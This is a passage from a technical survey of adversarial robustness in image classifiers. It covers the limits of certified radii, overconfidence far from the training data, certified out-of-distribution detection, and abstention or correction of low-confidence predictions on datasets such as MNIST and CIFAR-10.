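For photographs, the evidence comes from larger changes than certificates currently cover. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change of ℓ₂ size 19. Random noise of the same size is imperceptible. The ImageNet certificates described earlier reach a radius of only about 2. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers and changes of 32/255 could blend one class into another, both more than three times the usual 8/255. They expect the trade-off to matter on such data once networks become robust to larger changes.

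A network can be robust beyond the label-change distance and still score well on test data. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a model that, slightly simplified, has two features. The true label is the sign of the first feature, which is always +0.5 or −0.5. The second feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label in 99% of the data. A classifier that uses only the second feature is 99% accurate, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its prediction. But a change slightly above 0.5 can flip the sign of the first feature and with it the true label. For 99% of data points, the classifier therefore predicts the original label throughout the ball of radius 0.99, but it is not correct throughout that ball for any data point.

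The second feature is so informative because the dataset is less varied than the real world. In MNIST, for example, the number of pixels brighter than one half helps to identify an 8, even under ℓ∞ noise of 0.4, although it presumably has little to do with being an 8 in general. Rotating and shifting the training images made such shortcuts less useful. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than the ordinary network.

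### How far apart the classes are

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* seems to conflict with this, because it finds that images with different labels are far apart in standard data sets. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images with different labels. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses some of ImageNet's classes.

| Data set | Usual δ | Smallest distance | Half the smallest distance |
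|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The SVHN figure excludes three of 73,257 images. Two are copies of the same picture with different labels, and the third is very noisy. Restricted ImageNet has a few similar exceptions.

The paper proves that if all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class keeps the original label everywhere within r of every data point. Moving a data point by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the nearest class stays the same. In all four data sets, half the smallest distance between classes exceeds the usual δ, so the paper concludes that accuracy and robustness need not conflict.

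This theorem guarantees only agreement with the original label. On MNIST, half the smallest distance is 0.369, so a rule that copies the label of the nearest training image keeps every training image's label within 0.3. But people gave a different label to 26% of the test images edited by hand at that radius. If training images are similar in this respect, the rule mislabels some image within 0.3 of about a quarter of them, however well separated the training images are.

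Classes can also touch even when the samples drawn from them are far apart. Suppose data is spread evenly over a 100-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the true label depends on whether the first coordinate is above 0.5. The two classes share a boundary, and 6.3% of the data lies within 8/255 of it. But two points with different labels are close in the ℓ∞ norm only if they are close in all 100 coordinates. In a sample of 10,000 points, the chance that any two points with different labels are within 0.5 of each other is about 5 in a million. Judged by the distances between sampled points, the classes would appear to be at least 0.5 apart, about 16 times the usual radius of 8/255.

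*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* acknowledges that its theorem covers the whole distribution but its measurements cover only samples. It argues that close pairs must at least be rare, since none appear in the test sets. The cube example casts doubt on even this, because close pairs can be rare while points close to the other class's region are common. Even a gap between classes across the whole distribution would not cover inputs outside it. Tramèr and colleagues remark that even an infinitely large MNIST might not contain their altered images, because MNIST digits are centred and straightened.

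The existence of a robust classifier also doesn't mean that anyone can learn it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of data distributions, each of which has a classifier with 100% accuracy under attack. A linear classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy is easy to find for every distribution, because the sign of one coordinate always gives the label. But averaged over the family, every learning algorithm gets less than 51% accuracy under attack.

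### Overlapping classes and concentrated data

Some inputs have no certain label. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) gives the example of a photograph that seems to show a cat but could show the back of a dog. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can reach on such data. If the most likely class at an input has probability 0.8, even the best prediction there is wrong 20% of the time, and the Bayes error is the average of this minimum error rate over all inputs.

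Requiring robustness raises the lowest possible error rate. Zhang and Sun model this requirement by spreading each data point evenly over its ball, which makes neighbouring classes overlap more. They calculate that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't exceed 67.49%. The best methods reached 53.89% in 2017 and 62.84% in 2023, so by this calculation there is little room left to improve. *LipNeXt* certifies 81.7% at an ℓ₂ radius of 36/255, which is consistent with the limit because the limit falls as the radius grows.

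The 67.49% depends on an estimate of how likely each class is at each input, because nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* reports a very different result from methods that work directly with the recorded images, which put the lowest possible error under attack at zero for typical radii. Neither result is a reliable limit for CIFAR-10, because the recorded images can't show overlap between points that nobody sampled, and an estimated distribution may add overlap that isn't there.

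Zhang and Sun also define robustness by the original label, so their limit can be low even when every input's label is certain. In the cube, the true rule is always right, so the Bayes error is zero. But along any line perpendicular to the boundary, points where a classifier predicts 0 throughout the ball must be at least 2δ from points where it predicts 1 throughout the ball. So for δ = 8/255, no classifier can have a certified accuracy above 93.7%. The true rule reaches this limit, and it also classifies the remaining 6.3% of inputs correctly.

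The distribution of the data limits how often a classifier can stay correct on perturbed inputs, as well as how often its predictions can match the original label. Diochnos and colleagues prove that if all strings of 10,000 bits are equally likely and a classifier is wrong on 1% of them, an adversary who can flip about 117 bits can turn half of all strings into ones the classifier gets wrong. This holds for any classifier and any true labeling rule.

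Pal and colleagues show that robustness requires data concentrated in a small part of the space. Suppose the data have n dimensions and are scaled to fit inside a ball of radius 1. Suppose also that, for nearly all data points, a classifier keeps the original label throughout the ℓ₂ ball of radius δ around the point. Then at least one class has nearly all its data in a set whose volume is at most e^(−nδ) times that of the region the classifier assigns to that class.

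This is because these data points must lie at least δ inside that region, and in high dimensions nearly all of a region's volume is close to its surface. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5 becomes about 0.018 after scaling, so the set of these points can take up only about 10⁻²⁴ of the region's volume.

Concentration alone isn't enough, because two classes could be concentrated in the same place. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. For example, suppose each class has 99% of its data in its own small set and at most 2% within 2δ of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier predicts the original label throughout the ball for at least 97% of the data. Like the nearest-class rule, this classifier may be wrong at inputs whose true label has changed.

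### When a certificate does imply correctness

A certificate at x implies that the model is correct throughout the ball if its prediction at x is right and the true label does not change within the ball. The true label does not change if the label-change distance of x, measured in the same norm as the certificate, is greater than δ. If the ball also contains inputs that belong to no class, such as an unreadable scrawl, the conclusion applies only to the other inputs. If the model is right at x but the label-change distance is smaller than δ, the certificate proves that the model makes a mistake inside the ball.

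Let s be the share of points in a data set whose true label changes somewhere within δ. The share of points at which the model is correct throughout the ball is at least the certified accuracy minus s. For example, the IBP network of Mao and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 98.26% on MNIST at radius 0.1. If the true label changed within that radius for 1% of the images, the network would be correct throughout the ball for at least 97.26% of the images. No verifier can compute s, because it depends on the true labels of images outside the data set. Human editing gives only a lower limit on s.

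A deployed system receives the perturbed input x′, not the original x. If the prediction at x′ has a certificate of radius δ and the true label is the same at both points, the model is right at x′ exactly when it was right at x. An adversary can then obtain a certified wrong prediction only from an original that the model already got wrong. The CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP at radius 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 48.5%, so this could still be possible for up to 51.5% of the images.

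## Confident predictions far from the data

In the running example, the only data are at −1 and +1. At x = 10, which is 9 away from the nearest data point, the model's confidence is within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ of 1. The logit margin there is 40 and L is 4, so the certified radius is 10, ten times the radius at the data point +1.

The prediction at 10 is right only because the example defines the true label as the sign of x. Suppose the true label switches back to − beyond x = 5. The data, the model, the worst-case loss at δ = 0.5 and all the certificates stay the same, but the prediction at 10 is now wrong. Separation doesn't rule this out, because there is no data within δ of 10. Confidence-based global robustness covers the input at 10, but guarantees only that the prediction is stable.

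### Why confidence grows with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that almost all ReLU networks behave like this. The proof follows a ray from the origin through an input x, whose points are tx for growing t:

1. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides. Within a region, each ReLU unit either always passes its input on or always outputs zero, so every logit is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant.
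2. A straight line that leaves a convex region never returns to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.
3. In this last region, the logit of class k at the point tx is t(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where the weights vₖ and the constant aₖ no longer change.
4. The class with the largest vₖ·x gains on every other class at a constant rate. Its lead grows without limit, so its confidence tends to 1.

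For example, suppose there are two classes, and in the last region one class's score grows faster than the other's by 0.5 per unit of t but has a constant term 3 lower. That class takes the lead at t = 6, and by t = 16 it leads by 5, which gives a confidence of 0.993.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region, a condition Hein and colleagues expect any normally trained network to meet. It covers almost every direction, except those where two classes tie for the largest vₖ·x. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent the effect, because dividing the logits by a constant only delays confidence from approaching 1. Abstaining below a confidence threshold doesn't help either, because confidence eventually passes any threshold below 1.

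The theorem also assumes that inputs can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues tested what happens in practice by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until a network was 99.9% confident. Every image reached that confidence, at a median factor of 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. They then clipped the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, and each network was still more than 95% confident on over 98% of the images.

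Many recent networks use smooth units such as GELU instead of ReLUs, and the proof doesn't cover them. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a GELU network whose output diverged on both sides. Each GELU unit approaches zero on one side and a straight line on the other, so a network with units facing in both directions can diverge on both sides.

A well-calibrated classifier can still be overconfident far from its training data. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites ReLU units as a core reason for this overconfidence, and also reports that some recent models are among the best calibrated. Both can be true because calibration is an average over a test set and usually doesn't measure confidence on inputs unlike those in the set.

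Some classifiers do give low-confidence predictions far from the data. Hein and colleagues prove this for radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that each shrink exponentially with the squared distance from a training point. Far from all the training points, the logits are therefore nearly equal, and every class gets nearly the same probability.

### Large certificates for wrong labels

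The certified radius grows along with the confidence, so a certificate can be largest where there is no data to support the prediction. In the last region on a ray, the logit margin increases at a constant rate while L stays fixed, so the margin divided by L grows without limit. These certificates are valid, and the decision boundary is at least that far away. Randomized smoothing gives a similar result. Far enough from the boundary, almost all noisy copies of the input get the same class, and the certified radius reaches the maximum that sampling allows.

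Wrong predictions can also have large certified radii at inputs that look ordinary. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered images so that a certified classifier gave them the wrong class and a large certified radius. The changes were much larger than the certified radius but hard for a person to notice. The table compares the average certified radii of the altered and natural images under randomized smoothing with noise σ.

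| Data set | σ | Natural images | Altered images, wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the altered images have larger radii on average. This is true of CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the altered images have clearly smaller radii at the two higher noise levels. The ImageNet search tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

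They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with a variant of interval bound propagation. For the larger networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, an average of 33% of the altered images got a wrong class with a certificate, while 29% of natural images got the right class with one. At 2/255 the figures were 50% and 46%. (The paper's text gives about 15% for altered images at 2/255, which doesn't match its own table.)

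These results show that a certificate is not evidence of a correct label, though Ghiasi and colleagues call the certificates themselves "technically correct". The original image gets a different class, so if the altered image has a certificate of radius δ, the two must be more than δ apart, as they were in these experiments. The earlier argument that a certified wrong prediction can come only from an original the model already misclassified doesn't apply here, because it assumed a change of at most δ.

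Someone who receives an image usually can't tell how far it is from an unaltered original. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) points out that certificates can't distinguish clean inputs from adversarial ones, because both can be certified. Rejecting inputs with small certified radii therefore doesn't reliably remove altered images, and on CIFAR-10 it could favour them over clean ones.

### Networks that become unsure away from the data

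Changing the network's design can prevent confidence from growing with distance. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, add two simple models of how inputs are distributed. One gives the density f(x) of familiar inputs, meaning those that belong to the task, and the other gives the density u(x) of unfamiliar ones. For the latter they used a large collection of miscellaneous photographs. If the two kinds are equally common, an input is familiar with probability w = f(x)/(f(x) + u(x)). With n classes, the final probability of a class is then

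w × (the network's probability) + (1 − w)/n.

Both densities are sums of Gaussians, and the Gaussians for familiar inputs must be narrower than those for unfamiliar ones. Far from the data, f therefore shrinks much faster than u, so w tends to 0 and every class's probability tends to 1/n, however confident the original network is. Meinke and Hein also derive an explicit distance from the training data beyond which the confidence is within a chosen margin of 1/n.

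In the running example, f is an equal mixture of two normal distributions centred on −1 and +1, each with standard deviation 0.5, and u is a normal distribution centred on 0 with standard deviation 2.

| x | Original confidence | w | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.99999 | 0.002 | 0.501 |
| 10 | almost 1 | almost 0 | 0.500 |

The confidence at +1 also falls, because the two densities overlap there. The predicted class stays the same at every input, because the formula treats all classes alike. The prediction at 10 is therefore still +, with a certified radius of 10, but a system with a confidence threshold would now reject that prediction.

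The same method can give an upper bound on the confidence throughout a ball of radius R. Within the ball, f can't exceed the value it would have if every bump's centre were R closer, and u can't fall below the value it would have if every centre were R farther away. Putting these two values into the formula gives the bound.

Meinke and Hein tested this bound on 200 images of random noise per data set. Around each image, they found the largest ball where their network's confidence was provably at most 1.1/n, or 11% for ten classes. They searched the same balls for points where other networks were confident. For CIFAR-10, every ball contained a point where an ordinary network was more confident than on a typical test image. The same was true of a network trained with outlier exposure, which teaches a network to give all classes equal probability on unrelated images. Training for low confidence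 on unfamiliar inputs is still used. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), for example, combines it with Bayesian learning. By itself, however, this training guarantees nothing about inputs that were not in the training set.

Test error on CIFAR-10 was slightly higher than the ordinary network's, at 5.8% compared with 5.6%. On CIFAR-100 it was 25.9% compared with 23.3%, which is hard to reconcile with Meinke and Hein's claim of no loss in accuracy.

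### Bounds around unfamiliar images

Random noise is easy to tell from a photograph, and Gaussian bumps are too crude to give useful bounds near unfamiliar images that resemble the training data. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, instead use interval bound propagation to limit the difference between any two logits within an ℓ∞ ball, which gives an upper bound on confidence. For example, if there are ten classes and no two logits can differ by more than 1, the confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9e⁻¹) ≈ 0.23 everywhere in the ball. Their method, GOOD, trains the network to reduce this bound around unfamiliar images while it learns the ordinary task.

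One example is a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. A network trained with outlier exposure gave it a confidence of 15%, but changing each pixel by at most 0.01 raised the confidence to 100%. For a network trained with GOOD, the confidence provably stays below 22.7% under any such change.

The table shows how well confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images, measured by AUC. The AUC is the probability that a random familiar image gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing would score 50%. The guaranteed AUC assumes an adversary changes every unfamiliar image, within the radius, to raise its confidence as much as possible.

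| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Radius | Outlier exposure, unaltered | Outlier exposure, under attack | GOOD, unaltered | GOOD, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 in grey | 0.3 | 100.0% | 92.4% | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 0.3 | 92.7% | 50.9% | 99.0% | 3.3% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 100.0% | 62.5% | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 92.4% | 11.0% | 85.6% | 42.3% |
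| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.01 | 97.6% | 3.7% | 94.0% | 38.0% |

The guarantees are strong when the two kinds of image are very different. For CIFAR-10 they are below 50%, so they don't guarantee that the network does better than guessing under attack, although they are well above what outlier exposure achieved. The low figure for letters may be partly unavoidable, because changes within a radius of 0.3 can turn some MNIST digits into others and probably some letters into digits.

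GOOD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.1%, the same as for an ordinary network of the same design. The CIFAR-10 results in the table come from a version that applied the bound to only 80% of the unfamiliar training images. Applying it to all of them made unaltered images harder to separate, lowering the AUC on unaltered CIFAR-100 images to 70.0%, compared with 84.3% for the ordinary network. The unfamiliar training images included some from CIFAR-10's own classes, so forcing low confidence on them also lowered confidence on familiar images.

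Interval bounds are too loose for deep networks, which limits GOOD to fairly shallow ones and rules out ImageNet. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) solves this by training a separate small network to estimate w, the probability that an input is familiar. Only this network has to be certifiable, so the classifier can have any design. When the two networks' outputs are combined, the final confidence is at most 1/n + (1 − 1/n)w, where n is the number of classes. If there are ten classes and w is proven to stay below 0.1 throughout a ball, the confidence there is at most 0.19.

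The small network also prevents overconfidence far from the data. Its last layer has only negative weights, and the ReLU units that feed into it never output negative numbers. As an input moves outwards and any of these outputs grows, the score for "familiar" falls without limit and w tends to 0. Meinke and colleagues report almost no loss in accuracy or in the detection of unaltered unfamiliar images. But a low w on familiar images also lowers the confidence of their predictions. At w = 0.5, a ten-class prediction can't have a confidence above 0.55, so an operator has to balance the strength of the guarantee against confidence on familiar inputs.

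Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, certify out-of-distribution detection within ℓ₂ balls. Their method works with any network and needs no extra training. They report that it improves detection over earlier approaches by an average of about 13% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100.

Newer work tends to measure an input's distance from the training data in a network's internal representation instead of in pixels. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) has the classifier abstain when the nearest training example is unusually far away in this representation. Its guarantee of detecting adversarial examples applies only when the change to the input exceeds a minimum size. Robustness certificates cover small changes, so they could complement this guarantee, but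 changes too large for the certificate and too small for the detection guarantee might be covered by neither.

*PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond to interventions, relies on a theorem that the density of a ReLU network's internal representation tends to zero along almost every ray. The theorem requires that the network's linear map in each region has independent rows. If moving an input in some directions had no effect on its representation, the input could move far away without the density of that representation changing.

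Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the observation that small changes lower a network's confidence more easily on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. They search near each input for the lowest confidence and use it to decide whether the input is familiar. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, this reduced the rate of missed unfamiliar images by more than 10% compared with the best earlier methods. The method provides no guarantee, and it would fail on the distant inputs in Hein and colleagues' theorem, where small changes barely affect the confidence.

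### Searching for the most confident input

Some systems use a model's scores to choose inputs. For example, a program might generate thousands of candidate molecules and keep the one that a classifier labels safe with the highest confidence, or an AI system might search for the action that a learned model scores highest. A classifier that is almost always right on natural inputs can still be wrong about the input such a search returns.

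The bound on confident errors applies to random data points, so it weakens quickly under selection. If at most 2.2% of random draws from the data are confident errors, the chance that N draws include at least one is at most N × 2.2%, which exceeds 100% at 46 draws. A search for the most confident candidate will select an error if the errors have the highest confidence. A search that can construct new inputs may leave the data distribution, and then the bound doesn't apply. In the running example, maximising confidence pushes x towards infinity, and so does requiring a large certified radius.

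One reply is that developers can add the inputs the search finds to the training data, label them correctly and retrain. Hein and colleagues' experiments show how well this can work. They trained one network on noise images with equal probabilities as the target, and another on noise altered by searching within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 for the point of highest confidence. The table gives the average confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks.

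| Input | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| SVHN | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

Training on noise lowered confidence on noise, but a short search near the noise still found inputs with very high confidence. Training on the results of such searches mostly fixed this too, without lowering test accuracy, but did not change the confidence for CIFAR-100 images. It also moved the overconfident region without removing it. The median factor by which noise had to be multiplied to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. If inputs are unbounded, retraining cannot remove high confidence far from the data in a ReLU network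 that meets the theorem's conditions.

Within the range of valid images, retraining may do much better. When Hein and colleagues returned the scaled noise to that range, the retrained CIFAR-10 network gave only 3.4% of it a confidence above 95%, compared with 99.9% for the ordinary network. But the retrained SVHN network's figure was still 50.2%. Such searches can also miss confident inputs. Meinke and colleagues broke two published defences against overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs by designing better attacks.

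Retraining also needs correct labels. Noise is easy to label because it belongs to no class, but a person may need to judge other search results. Adversarial training avoids this by copying the label of a nearby data point, which isn't possible when no data point is nearby. Asking people is slow, and they may be wrong about inputs that a search has selected for looking good. Some evidence from the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is encouraging, since changes large enough to fool it often visibly altered the digit, for example by turning a 9 into a 7. But the searches for these changes started from real digits and stayed within a limited distance of them, so they don't show what an unrestricted search would find.

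Each round of retraining also changes which inputs the next search finds, so a low loss on the earlier results doesn't bound the error rate on new ones. To measure that rate, developers can stop retraining, run the search many times from independent random starts and have people label the results. If 300 results are all correct, the error rate of that search is below 1% with 95% confidence. Developers would need a new sample if they ran a longer search or retrained the model again.

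## Refusing or correcting low-confidence predictions

A low worst-case loss limits confident errors much more tightly than hesitant ones, so a classifier should avoid many errors by abstaining when its confidence is below a threshold. Wu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified correctly. They used their attack to search for the most confident errors near these images, then counted how many of those errors and how many of the unaltered images passed the threshold.

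| Attack radius (ℓ∞) | Threshold | Wrong without abstention | Wrong with abstention | Unaltered images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.90 | 11% | 2.2% | 86.7% |
| 0.010 | 0.99 | 11% | 0.0% | 72.6% |
| 0.015 | 0.90 | 14% | 5.4% | 89.6% |
| 0.020 | 0.90 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 90.0% |
| 0.030 | 0.90 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 90.0% |
| 0.030 | 0.99 | 34.7% | 16.0% | 76.5% |

On an ordinary network, abstention hardly helped. At radius 0.010 and a threshold of 0.90, wrong predictions fell only from 99.3% to 99.1%.

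Abstention also has a drawback on the robust network. In every setting that Wu and colleagues tested, the threshold refused unaltered images more often than it stopped attacks. At radius 0.030 and a threshold of 0.99, it refused 235 correctly classified images and stopped 187 attacks. Abstaining can still be worthwhile if attacks are common or if a wrong answer does much more harm than a refusal.

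These results were measured with an attack that missed some errors. At the slightly larger radius of 8/255, the attacks of Mądry and colleagues succeeded on about 48% of the images that the same network classified correctly, compared with 34.7% here. The error rates with abstention may therefore also be too low.

### Why abstention works less well at larger radii

The share of errors found that had a confidence of 0.90 or more rose from 20% at radius 0.010 to 86% at radius 0.030. Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be because adversarial training uses gradient descent to search for the worst point in each ball, and may explore only a small part of a large ball. Training would then make the confidence reliable only close to each image. They consider a second explanation more fundamental: a ball of radius 0.03 also contains images that are almost random noise, so it is unreasonable to demand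 confident, correct predictions throughout. They suggest demanding them only within about 0.01 and training the network to be unsure farther out.

Their experiment doesn't test either explanation, and there is some evidence against both. Mądry and colleagues ran gradient descent from many random starts and found tightly clustered losses, which suggests that it searches the ball fairly well. As for the second explanation, a change of 0.03 per pixel is hard to see and much smaller than the gaps between differently labelled CIFAR-10 images.

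Some decline is expected anyway, because a larger radius lets an attacker go farther past the decision boundary. In the running example, an attacker with a radius of 1.2 can move the data point at +1 to −0.2, where the model predicts − with confidence 0.690. With a radius of 1.6, the attacker can reach −0.6, where the confidence is 0.917.

### Moving to a more confident point

A classifier can try to correct a low-confidence prediction instead of abstaining. Wu and colleagues search within a distance s of the input for the point where the network is most confident, and return the class predicted there. The search runs once for each class and changes the input to raise that class's probability, which is the same computation as a targeted attack. One variant subtracts a distance penalty from the confidence, and another takes the nearest point whose confidence passes a threshold.

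If an attacker has already moved a data point x by up to a, a search of radius s can end as far as s + a from x. Separation limits confident errors only within δ of x, so the argument for correction requires s + a ≤ δ. If s = a, the argument covers only attacks of size up to δ/2.

Wu and colleagues' Proposition 3 shows what correction can achieve under one more assumption. The proof has four steps:

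1. By (p, q, δ)-separation, for all but a share q of data points, no wrong class reaches probability p anywhere within δ.
2. Assume that, for each of these data points, every input z within a of x has some point within s of z where the true label's probability is at least p.
3. The most confident point within s of z then has confidence at least p. It is within δ of x, where no wrong class reaches p, so the class predicted there is the true label.
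4. Every wrong class therefore has a probability of at most 1 − p at that point.

With p = 0.9, the original network could assign wrong classes a confidence of almost 0.9 within radius δ. The corrected classifier assigns them at most 0.1 within the smaller radius a.

The assumption in step 2 is strong because it covers every input the attacker can produce. It becomes much weaker when s is at least a, because the search can then reach x, and the network only needs to be correct and p-confident there. When s is smaller than a, the search may not reach x, so confident correct predictions must exist all around x. Protecting against attacks larger than δ/2 requires this stronger condition.

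The rejection experiment gives an idea of how much the proposition guarantees in practice when p = 0.9, δ = 0.030 and s = a = 0.015. Of the correctly classified images, 90.0% had a confidence of at least 0.9, and the attack found 0.9-confident errors within 0.030 of 29.7%. Even if the attack missed no such errors, the argument guarantees a correct answer for only 60.3% of the correctly classified images. Without any correction, the network withstood the attack at radius 0.015 on 86% of them, so the proposition doesn't show that correction is an improvement.

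Correction can help only when a wrong prediction has low confidence and the model predicts the correct class with higher confidence at a nearby input. In the running example, correction never changes a prediction, because the model's confidence rises with distance from the boundary at 0. From −0.2 with s = 0.5, the search moves to −0.7, where the model is more confident in the same wrong class.

In the CIFAR-10 test, Wu and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified images once for each of the nine wrong classes, producing 9,000 altered images.

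| | s = a = 0.010 | s = a = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before correction | 352 | 469 |
| Wrong predictions that correction fixed | 94 | 114 |
| Right predictions that correction spoiled | 27 | 20 |
| Wrong after correction | 285 | 375 |

Correction removed about a fifth of the errors. Wu and colleagues emphasise that the true label was among the two most confident candidates for about 99% of the altered images. They don't report how often the true label was among the network's top two classes before the search, so it is unclear how much of the 99% is due to correction. The attacks also targeted only the original network. An attacker who knew about the correction would look for an input whose most confident neighbour is misclassified, and might find more errors.

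### Detection at one radius, classification at half of it

The factor of two in Wu and colleagues' method also appears in a general theorem. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) compares ordinary classifiers with detectors, classifiers that can also reject an input. A detector is robust at a data point x with radius δ if it classifies x correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every other input within δ of x.

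Any detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects:

1. Run the detector, and return its class if it accepts the input.
2. If it rejects the input, search within δ/2 for an input that it accepts, and return that input's class.

Suppose the detector is robust at x and an attacker has moved x by at most δ/2. The search in step 2 can always succeed, because x itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. Any accepted input that the search finds is within δ of x, so its class is correct. If the detector is robust at radius δ for 75% of the data, the new classifier is robust at radius δ/2 for at least 75%. The same reasoning appears in coding theory, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

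Tramèr also proves a converse: a classifier that is robust at radius δ/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at radius δ. The detector rejects any input that has a differently classified point within δ/2. If it accepted an input within δ of x and gave it a wrong class, the classifier would predict that wrong class at the midpoint between the input and x. This is impossible, because the midpoint is within δ/2 of x, where the classifier is right. Tramèr states the converse for any measure of distance, but the proof needs a midpoint. The proof fails for strings of bits with δ = 1, because no string lies halfway between two strings that differ in one bit.

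These theorems can be used to check claims about detectors. Tramèr reviewed 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One paper claimed 75% accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ₂ radius of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy under attack at radius 1.45, where the best known result was 30%. Another claimed robustness to changes to MNIST digits larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. Most of the papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade them, and better attacks later broke many of the detectors.

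The theorem alone doesn't refute such a claim, because the search in step 2 is intractable for a deep network and a classifier with unlimited computing time might be better than any practical one. Tramèr thinks such an advantage is unlikely because data seems to limit robustness more than computation does. For example, adversarial training reaches 100% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty is generalising to new ones.

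Certified results on CIFAR-10 fit the theorem closely. A certified classifier reached 39% at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. At twice these radii, they reached 33% and 32%. Tramèr notes that the comparison means less for certified methods, because unlimited computation would clearly help with proofs by letting a verifier check every point in a ball.

### Training the network to be unsure between classes

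Stutz and colleagues developed confidence-calibrated adversarial training along the lines that Wu and colleagues had suggested. Standard adversarial training teaches a network to predict the correct class confidently throughout the ball, whereas this method teaches it to do so only at the data point itself and to become less confident with distance. Half of each training batch consists of ordinary images. For the other half, the method finds the point within δ of each image where a wrong class is most probable, and trains the network to output a mixture of the true label and equal probabilities for all classes. The weight of the true label in this mixture is (1 − d/δ)¹⁰, where d is the point's distance from the original image. With ten classes, the target probability for the true label is 1 at the image, 0.41 at a tenth of the radius, and about 0.10 from half the radius onwards.

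The method is meant to make the network unsure beyond δ and under other kinds of change to the input as well, so that a threshold can reject those inputs. Stutz and colleagues prove an advantage only in a toy problem with two inputs, where their method classifies both correctly and adversarial training does not. The evidence for real networks is empirical.

The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10 among accepted inputs. The threshold refuses at most 1% of the unaltered images that each network classifies correctly. Both networks were trained only on ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.03.

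| Change to the image | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| ℓ∞, 0.03 | 59.9% | 68.4% |
| ℓ∞, 0.06 | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| ℓ₂, 2 | 98.3% | 52.2% |
| ℓ₁, 24 | 98.0% | 58.8% |

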